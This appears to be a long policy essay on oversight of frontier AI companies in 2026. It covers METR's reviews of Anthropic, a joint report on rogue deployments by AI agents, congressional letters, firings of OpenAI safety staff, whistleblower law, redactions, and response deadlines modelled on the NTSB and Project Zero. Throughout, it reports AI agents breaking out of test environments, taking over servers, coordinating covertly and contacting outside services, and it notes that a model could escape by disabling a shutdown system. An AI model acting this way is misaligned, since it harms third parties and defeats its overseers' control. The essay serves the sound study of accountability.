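In November, METR published its review of the August section on automated research together with a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR had much deeper access this time, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could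 and could not discuss.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

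The public statement was consistent with a figure of 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have assumed 1.3. METR's review corrected that impression for its readers, but describing the acceleration more accurately did not slow it.

There is good evidence that these reviews changed documents, but little that they changed practices. The clearest changes in practice that Anthropic announced in 2026 followed its security incidents. On August 31, the company described a month's worth of new measures. Some of METR's influence was indirect; for example, Anthropic found another incident while assembling transcripts for METR. Companies may also act on advice without crediting the adviser, so the public record probably understates what the reviews achieved.

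In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Judging by the reviews, this seems too dismissive of what a persistent reader can achieve by asking questions, since Anthropic did correct its answer about training pressure. But Gyges is right about the limits, because METR could recommend that Anthropic monitor ten times as many sessions and Anthropic could decline without giving a reason.

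### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, used the same process to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

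The companies had no right to approve the joint report as a whole, which was an improvement on the veto Anthropic held over METR's earlier reviews. But METR offered them other protections to get them to take part. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether any did. METR also disclosed redactions only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

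METR was open about how much it depended on good relations with the companies. It rarely pushed back on redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, whereas *Gender Shades* published each company's results side by side. METR's joint report shows that the industry has a problem, but customers, employees and regulators who want to put pressure on the worst performer can't tell from it which company that is.

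METR probably had no other way to get access. Buolamwini and Gebru could test products that anyone could use, but METR needed models and monitoring records that only the companies could supply. Naming the worst of the four companies might have given the report more effect in 2026, but it might also have led fewer companies to take part in 2027.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which could provide the second measurement that most AI audits lack. It would be harder to interpret than the second face analysis test, because the danger changes along with the safeguards. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months as models grew more capable. Suppose agents make 100 serious attempts to escape control in one period and the safeguards stop 90 percent, so 10 succeed. The companies then respond to the findings and stop 95 percent, but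 more capable agents make 300 attempts, so 15 succeed. The risk would have risen even though the companies had fixed half of the weakness METR found.

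## Who should see the full record, and what does a wider audience cost?

METR read the four companies' private records but could not order any of them to fix what it found. A board of directors can replace a chief executive, but its members may not have the time or expertise to find the flaw in a 186-page report. A recipient can bring about a correction only if they can see and understand the fault, have a reason to act, and have some way to make the company respond.

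### Comparing the recipients

The table gives rough answers for a company that distributes its records much as Anthropic does.

| Recipient | What they can see | Whether they can understand it | What they gain by acting | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible team | Raw logs, alerts and transcripts | Usually better than anyone | A safer system, but perhaps a delayed launch | Changes to their own system |
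| Other staff | Full or lightly redacted report | Often, if it concerns work like theirs | A safer company, at some risk to their careers | Nothing |
| Board or trust | Full report, leaders' decisions and staff comments | Partly, with expert help | Fulfilling their duty to the company or its mission | An outside review or a change of leadership |
| External reviewers | Full report and whatever else the company supplies | Yes, within their specialty | A reputation for candor, though criticism may cost them future access | Nothing |
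| Competitors | Public report | Yes | Avoiding the same fault | Changes to their own systems |
| Business customers | Public report and anything their contract provides | Some large ones can | Protecting their own data and operations | Better terms, if the company needs their business |
| Regulators | Public report and whatever the law requires | Depends on their staff | Doing their job | Whatever the law allows |
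| Legislators | Public report and replies to their letters | Partly, with expert help | Publicity and better laws | Little alone; testimony as a committee; new laws as a majority |
| Press and public | Public report and leaks | Specialists can | A story, or safer products | Nothing directly |

Nobody on this list has everything oversight requires, so it matters whether they can pass problems to one another. Suppose an outside reviewer has an 80 percent chance of recognizing a fault but no power to correct it. A regulator recognizes only 10 percent of faults unaided, but orders corrections for 80 percent of the faults it knows about. Without the reviewer's findings, the regulator corrects 8 percent of faults. If the reviewer can share its findings, and the two notice faults independently, the regulator learns of 82 percent of faults and corrects about 66 percent. A confidentiality agreement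 that let the reviewer speak only to the company would prevent most of this gain.

California gives its regulators some of the access that the public lacks. Under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI developers, companies must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, these summaries are confidential, and amendments removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

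Customers with more bargaining power could supply some of the missing pressure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments require audits of the companies they buy AI from and quickly settle how far insurance covers AI risks. Insurers are particularly promising because, unlike satisfied customers, they have a reason to care about damage to third parties if they have to pay for it. They could demand an audit before selling a policy, without reading any logs themselves.

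### What Casar's letters achieved

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic some of the most useful questions about its security incidents, but he could not make the company answer them. On August 10, 2026, he led dozens of members of Congress in requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies replied, but neither was as transparent as he had demanded.

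On September 2, Casar (2026) told Anthropic that its response was "insufficient" and that it had not released its logs or fully answered most of the questions. For example, he still did not know how many times in the past year a model the company used internally had acted outside its authorized environment, which internal systems such a model could reach, or what rules Anthropic had for telling its leaders, the victims and the government about an incident.

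Perhaps his best question was whether anyone had collected network logs from the test machines and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The answer would help show whether the break-ins went unnoticed because Anthropic and Irregular each left the checking to the other.

A week after Casar asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that its three incidents were the only ones, the company disclosed a fourth. The discovery came from preparations for METR's investigation, not from his letter. Soon after the letter, Anthropic also published results from follow-up experiments, which Casar had complained of knowing too little about. He may have influenced how soon or how fully the company published, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

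There is a good argument for releasing the logs. Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behavior, and he pointed out that no outsider could test this without the logs. However, raw logs of real break-ins could expose the victims' weaknesses and teach other people the technique. A company can avoid that by showing the logs to an outside reviewer instead of publishing them, but the value of the review depends on how freely the reviewer can investigate.

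OpenAI's critics thought its reviewers had too little freedom. Rep. Casar's office objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release, and noted that the investigators themselves could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. In another letter, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the review and limited its data to one week. Congress or a government agency could address the objection about reviewers' freedom by choosing the reviewer and setting the terms, without putting the logs online.

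Casar gave both companies until September 15 to respond. He sits on the House oversight committee, which can compel testimony and documents, but he does not chair it. He and his colleagues had to ask the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, in a letter dated August 10 (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). A legislator's power over a company therefore depends heavily on persuading other legislators to use their powers.

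### A trust that can ask for a review

Anthropic's policy requires it to conduct an external review of a risk report, or of any section, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The Trust can also declare, without the chief executive's agreement, that a report is significantly redacted, which is one of the two conditions for a compulsory full review.

It is unclear whether the Trust requested a review of the August 2026 report. METR reviewed two of the report's sections, but the Trust may not have requested either review. The policy also allows the review to be private, so the public might never hear of it. The power to request a review may discourage a company from hiding things even when it isn't used, but outsiders can't tell whether the Trust decided against a review or never considered one. Anthropic could fix this by stating in each report whether the Trust had requested a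 review.

The power to call in experts matters because the Trust's members don't have to be AI experts themselves. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His background prepares him well to notice an evasive argument, but he would probably still want help judging whether a monitor catches enough bad runs.

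### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see and understand more than most other readers, but they have the most to lose. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

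OpenAI said all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. In a public statement, it described a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish the details of any violation.

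News reports suggested what those details might be. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs. OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

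The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. They denied sharing confidential information with outsiders, and said in a joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before passing it on.

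The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The different reasons that Korbak and Wang reported are consistent with OpenAI's claim that it found several violations, but they also mean no single published rule explains all three dismissals. OpenAI may be unable to explain the dismissals in detail without revealing the sensitive material or private personnel matters. But until it gives details, its other employees have to guess what they may safely say to an outside reviewer, and cautious employees will underestimate how much they can say.

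This weakens outside reviews even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal. An employee who could lose her job for misjudging what to tell a reviewer will tend to answer only what she is asked. Anthropic's agreement for METR's investigation of its incidents handles this better because it expressly allows employees to share confidential information with METR. OpenAI could protect its secrets and its staff by listing in advance what a contact may share, and with whom.

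An earlier warning at OpenAI suggests that reaching the right person isn't always enough either. On October 29, Casar and other House Democrats wrote that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers relied on the *New York Times* for this account, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned the warning.

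If the account is accurate, somebody noticed the fault and told executives who could have corrected it but chose not to. Telling 200 more employees would have helped only if they could have changed the executives' minds, whereas one board member with the same information might have overruled the executives. The 20 lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13.

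### Where an employee can take a warning

Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its policy has some protection against reports going to someone with a conflict of interest. Employees can send a report to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and can choose whether to tell the public. The main weakness is that the company investigates itself.

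California's SB 53 gives employees another way to report concerns. The law has two levels of whistleblower protection, as the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. All employees are protected when they report illegal conduct. Those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear exactly who belongs to this smaller group, so an engineer may not know whether she is protected until after she has reported a risk.

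Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An engineer who found that a monitor would miss another break-in like the one at Hugging Face might struggle to show that the danger was that large. She might instead argue that her company had broken the law by misleading the public about its monitoring, but the law exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

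Whether the statute protects an employee depends on whom she tells. The version FindLaw reproduces lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in the protected group who have authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee could therefore be safer taking a technical concern to an attorney general's office that may not understand it than to an evaluator that would.

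California's new AI law requires a developer to provide a way to report anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. This looks like a serious gap, because some contractors were better placed than most of Anthropic's staff to notice the missing filters on its contractor platforms.

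The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as current and former employees. They would need to have acted in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The bill was still before a Senate committee in June 2026, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

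Even this bill would not protect someone who went public. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add protection for public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This seems a good compromise, because a company could expect a warning to stay private if it responded properly but would risk press coverage if it ignored the warning.

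### What publicity does to candor

People may also say less when they expect the public to read their words. The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, but most members believed nobody kept a word-for-word record. In 1993 they learned that transcripts going back to 1976 existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said once they expected publication.

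Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee became less likely to voice disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed once they knew transcripts of their meetings would be published. A member who disagrees in private can be persuaded and forget the matter, but if the public will eventually read the exchange, she risks looking foolish for having been the only one to object.

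Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found a more mixed result in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to measure which topics each member discussed, and compared newer members with experienced ones. Publicity should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation to build. Comparing people in the same meetings also helps separate the effect of publicity from changes in the economy that might have given everyone less to argue about.

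After 1993, newer members came better prepared. When the committee discussed the economy, they covered a wider range of topics and referred more to data. But when it debated interest rates, they joined less in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to Greenspan's choice of topics. Hansen and colleagues also estimated how much each member influenced what others went on to discuss. Newer members became more influential, which suggested that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

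An AI company could try to encourage careful preparation without encouraging conformity by sharing some records more widely than others. The experts who write a risk report will probably check their work more carefully if outsiders are going to read it. A junior researcher commenting on the draft is more like a new committee member disagreeing with Greenspan, and she may be franker if only the company's leaders, the board and outside reviewers will see her comments.

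The company could still tell the public what staff disagreed about without naming anyone. Readers of the August report learned from Claude's review that senior people had disagreed about a risk rating, which is more useful to them than a record of who said what. A five-year delay like the Federal Reserve's would do little good in AI because the company would have replaced the models many times by then.

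The comparison has limits because committee members were already public figures with secure positions, and their votes were public before 1993. An employee who can lose her job may react more strongly to publicity. She may also gain less from a reputation for careful preparation if nobody outside the company knows her name.

### Leaks and redactions

Adding readers makes a company more likely to find a fault in a record, but by the same formula it also makes a leak more likely when the record contains a secret. If each of *n* readers has the same small chance *q* of leaking the record, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses an invented *q* of 0.1 percent and, for comparison, repeats the earlier figures for detecting a fault when readers may share a blind spot.

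| Readers | Chance that somebody detects the fault | Chance that somebody leaks the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 32% | 5% |
| 200 | 49% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 63% |

Going from 200 readers to 1,000 raises the chance of detection by about one percentage point and the chance of a leak by 45 points. These numbers depend entirely on the assumptions, but the pattern is more general: once readers start catching the same problems, each new reader adds almost nothing to detection and still increases the risk of a leak. This is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's decision to stop giving all regular-clearance staff the unredacted report.

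The effect of a leak depends on what is in the record. The public may well be better off if it learns that executives ignored a warning. But a leak that explains how to get past a monitor may mainly help attackers, and future models could learn from it too. A company can often separate these two kinds of information by moving the technical details into an appendix with fewer readers.

Anthropic's grounds for redaction protect different people. Public safety redactions protect possible victims, and privacy redactions protect the individuals in the record. Legal redactions cover matters such as export controls, national security and contracts with other companies. Intellectual property redactions mainly protect Anthropic, and because they include "confidential business information", they could cover much that is merely embarrassing. The policy's list is also explicitly incomplete, so Anthropic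 can redact for other reasons.

Marking each redaction lets readers ask about what was removed. The contents page of Anthropic's February risk report listed an "[Appendix redacted]", so readers knew the appendix existed but not what it covered. Anthropic now also aims to give a brief reason for each redaction in the public report, though it warns that many reasons will be very general.

An outside reviewer can test those reasons by reading both versions. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer doing a full review must describe the general scope of the redactions and say whether they agree with the stated reasons. They must also judge whether the company fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any redacted material affects their disagreements with the report.

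Suppose the public report describes a monitor as effective but redacts a paragraph about its failure on one kind of task. The reviewer could write that the company had good reason to withhold a passage about monitoring, but that the passage made the reviewer think the risk was higher than the public version suggests. This would warn readers without revealing which task to exploit. METR took a similar approach in its spring review of Anthropic's February report.

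A redacted record can still help an attacker, who may read that a monitor has an important weakness and know that it is worth looking for. The company could therefore set an end date for a redaction made for public safety, publishing the passage once it has fixed the weakness. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors automatically withdraw findings when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

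A reviewer can also vouch only for what the company let it see. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on the company's own information. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. A reviewer who judges redactions should therefore state what access it had and any power the company had to block publication. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish may hesitate to call a redaction unjustified.

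### Which version for whom

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and giving outsiders a summary or a redacted version. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in auditors being the ones who see everything. Their recommendation still fits the evidence fairly well, but it leaves out several readers who could make good use of a different version.

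| Version | Recipients | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs, alerts and transcripts | Responsible team; external reviewers, who can choose their own samples | The team can find the cause, and the reviewers can check what the company left out of its report |
| Full report with staff objections | Board or trust, external reviewers, and regulators that can keep it confidential | They can overrule the company's leaders or publicly contradict them |
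| Full report | Staff whose work it covers, plus some from other teams | They can notice omissions and compare it with the public version |
| Lightly redacted report | All other staff | They may know about a system that the authors forgot |
| Specific warning about a type of fault | Competitors and affected customers | They can check their own systems without seeing anyone's secrets |
| Public report with the reviewers' verdict | Legislators, press and public | They can judge whether to demand more |

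The company should give the full report to staff chosen for what they know, rather than at random, and should include people who had no part in writing it. The version for everyone else should still name every system the assessment covers, even if it omits how the safeguards work.

Affected customers and competitors need less information than the full report contains, but they often need it sooner. If an AI agent breaks into a company's server, the company needs to know the time, the route and the credentials involved well before anyone finishes a risk report. A competitor needs only enough information to search its own records, such as the fact that a supposedly offline test had reached the internet.

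How much legislators should see depends on what they are doing. The public report is enough for a member who wants to press a company for answers. A committee investigating an incident may need the logs themselves. It would do better to review them confidentially, with an expert it chooses, than to rely on a public version from which the company has removed the disputed evidence.

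## What duties make a recipient act on a record?

A committee, board, regulator or manager can read the logs, hear from an expert and still do nothing. Whether a finding leads to a correction depends partly on what the recipient must do next and what happens if they don't do it.

Five duties can help, each at a different point between the record and the correction.

| Duty | What tends to happen without it |
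|---|---|
| Named owner | Each reader leaves the finding to the others |
| Deadline | The owner means to deal with it and never does |
| Default action if nobody decides | A dangerous test keeps running while people discuss it |
| Written response | Nobody can tell a refusal from an oversight |
| Check on the fix | The company closes the finding because someone changed something |

The duties work best together. Without a deadline, the owner of a finding can postpone acting on it forever, and she can ignore a deadline if missing it has no consequences. A written refusal to act can be useful because people who disagree can challenge the reasons it gives.

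The default action needs the most thought because it determines what happens when people are unsure. Suppose an alert has a chance *q* of being real, pausing the test costs *C*, and letting a real problem continue costs *L*. Pausing is the better choice when *qL* is greater than *C*, or when *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. If a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and a break-in would do $10 million of damage, the company should pause for any alert with more than a 0.5 percent chance of being real.

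In the earlier example, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs falls just short of that threshold, because only 0.4 percent of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent, about 4 percent of its flags are correct and an automatic pause is clearly worthwhile. Improving the monitor therefore also makes a stricter default easier to justify.

### Laws that require a reply

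The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States, but it can't order anyone to make changes. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, however, federal law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for whatever it accepts and reasons for whatever it rejects. The public can read the reply.

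The NTSB then labels the reply acceptable or unacceptable and tracks the recommendation until the NTSB, not the recipient, decides to close it.

The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations, a high rate for a body that can't compel anyone to act. The duty to reply can't fully explain that rate. The figure includes recommendations to companies and states, which don't share the Secretary's legal duty to answer, and the NTSB may avoid recommending things it expects recipients to refuse. The figure also doesn't measure how quickly recipients act. The NTSB began calling for automatic train control after a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, after another fatal crash, and railroads finished installing it in 2020.

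In England and Wales, when a coroner's investigation into a death reveals a danger that could kill other people, the coroner must report it to someone with the power to reduce it, such as a hospital or a government department. The recipient has 56 days to describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it will do nothing.

On paper this is almost the same duty, but many recipients appear to ignore it. In *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (2023), Harrison France, Jeffrey Aronson and colleagues looked for replies to coroners' reports from 2013 to 2022 about deaths that involved medicines. Of the 1,245 replies they expected, 630 (51 percent) were missing from the judiciary's website. Some recipients may have sent replies that were never posted there, so the true share who failed to reply could be lower.

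The law sets no penalty for ignoring a coroner, and coroners have no ongoing duty to check whether promised changes were made. The NTSB deals with the same department year after year and has staff who follow each recommendation, whereas a hospital may hear from a particular coroner only once. This difference probably matters more than whether the recipient has 56 or 90 days to reply. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of organizations that had failed to reply, which makes not replying at least somewhat embarrassing.

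An AI company could copy the NTSB's process for handling recommendations fairly easily. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to all of its internal use of Claude Code. A duty to respond would have required Anthropic to accept the recommendation in full, accept it in part or refuse it by a set date, and METR could have decided when to close it.

### Publicity that depends on the fix

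The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, has a stronger threat, which is to publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls. It routinely publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 keeps the quality-control criticisms confidential for 12 months. If the firm satisfies the PCAOB within that time, they stay confidential for good. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes them.

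If the inspector publishes only when the firm fails to make a repair, the firm has a reason to act that immediate publication doesn't give it. Suppose the repair costs $2 million and bad publicity costs $5 million. If the inspector publishes at once, the firm loses the $5 million whether or not it makes the repair. If the firm can prevent publication by making the repair, doing so saves it $3 million.

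This incentive leaves the public uninformed in the meantime, sometimes for years. When the PCAOB published its quality-control criticisms of Deloitte in October 2011, they came from a report more than three years old. Deloitte was the first of the four largest firms to have such criticisms published. Outsiders also can't judge the successful repairs, because the criticisms that led to them remain secret.

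AI models change so quickly that a year of secrecy would be far too long. A month might be reasonable for a weakness in a monitor. Secrecy would also be wrong when other people need the information to protect themselves, as the owner of a hacked server does.

Security researchers have tried to balance the same interests. When they find a flaw in another company's software, they often tell the vendor privately and set a date for publishing the details. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

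There is good evidence that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues estimated that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day would have about a 26 percent chance of releasing it within 30 days. With a 2.5 percent chance each day, its 30-day chance would be about 53 percent.

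Vendors also mostly meet Project Zero's deadline. The team reported 376 flaws under its 90-day rule from 2019 to 2021, and vendors fixed 93 percent of them. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. Many of these vendors were large companies with capable security teams, and the whole industry may have been getting faster, so the deadline doesn't explain all of the improvement.

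In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor, it announces the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Anyone can therefore see that the vendor has a problem to fix and how long it has left, but attackers learn little about how to exploit the flaw because the announcement omits technical details. AI companies could list the weaknesses in their monitoring in much the same way.

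OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* already assigns a security program manager to coordinate reports of flaws in other companies' products, keep the records and deal with the vendor. OpenAI reported the weakness in its package server to JFrog, which makes the software, on July 6, 2026, the day after responders found that agents had taken over the server.

That repair addressed only the weakness OpenAI knew about. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and within days agents escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. A useful check would have tested whether agents could still get out by any route, rather than whether staff had blocked the first one.

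| System | Time allowed | If the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation | 90 days to reply | The NTSB can keep the recommendation open and publicly call the response unacceptable |
| Coroner's report | 56 days to reply | The Chief Coroner may name the organization |
| PCAOB criticism of quality controls | 12 months to fix | The PCAOB publishes the criticism |
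| Project Zero report | 90 days to fix | Project Zero publishes the flaw |

The first two systems require an answer, while the other two require a repair. A repair deadline suits a fault with a clear remedy. When people disagree about whether there is a fault, as METR and Anthropic sometimes did, a deadline for a reasoned answer makes more sense.

### OpenAI's rules since the breach

OpenAI rewrote many of its duties after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the most important new rule. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

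This reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, on-call staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board and still advised that the test didn't need to stop. Under the new rule, the company would have expected them to pause, because the agents were doing what the alert indicated and staff couldn't have called it a false alarm.

However, the June alert came from a cybersecurity tool that had detected agents scanning the network, and the August rule covers alerts from a separate system that examines models' reasoning and actions. The rule would have helped only if that system had also raised an alert and rated it as severe. The rule also uses the word "expected", which is weaker than "required".

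The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. A company under commercial pressure might be tempted to cut monitoring to save money, which is a reason to have an outsider check the coverage.

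OpenAI was still planning other duties when it published its technical report on August 26. It was developing severity levels that would determine when staff must escalate a problem. It planned to specify which teams must join a response and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify victims or approve a restart. It was also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answered a page.

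On September 20, soon after the new arrangements took effect, a research model used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to contact an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about another two and a half hours to end the run by hand.

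Detection was much faster than in the summer, when the alert that exposed the escape came more than a week after it happened. The response was still slow. If the 30-minute deadline ran from this alert, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

A rule that stops a test only when nobody answers an alert would have had no effect in this case, because somebody did answer. Acknowledging an alert takes one click and doesn't commit the person to doing anything. It would be safer to stop the run unless someone with the authority to let it continue decides to and signs the decision.

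OpenAI afterward suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. TechSpot reported that OpenAI would abandon the training run involved and start a new one. On November 9 the company announced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

By November 18 the default was stricter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which the company said its system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Output from the most capable research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. This is the right default because a model could otherwise escape control by disabling Control Room. These claims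 come from OpenAI, and the September shutdown had also looked adequate before someone had to use it.

The table separates the rules that OpenAI has described as working from those it has only announced.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Pause within 30 minutes unless staff can establish a false alarm | In force by August 18 |
| Automatic pause when a research model reaches the internet | In force by November 18 |
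| Public reports on simpler incidents within 6 or 12 business days | Voluntary policy since September 16 |
| Severity levels that trigger escalation | Planned in August |
| Assigned response teams and decision rights | Planned in August |
| Framework for safety documentation before a major training run continues | In development in September |

Another useful default could be to stop a training run when its safety documentation is missing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Staff who wanted to proceed would then have a strong reason to write it.

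### When the clock starts

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets the company's deadlines for telling the public. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and that the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organizations, take longer.

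The slowest track therefore covers the incidents in which outsiders are most likely to have suffered harm. A company may need the delay to identify the victims and let them secure their systems. But if the hardest cases have no deadline, the company has an incentive to classify a case as hard. OpenAI has kept the option of issuing an initial notice before an investigation ends, and it could make that notice compulsory.

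A deadline that runs from when someone flags an incident also does not speed up detection. OpenAI described the first six reports as behavior it had observed in the past six months, but one involved an upload to a public website the previous October, which the company may have found late. TechSpot reported another case in which an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September.

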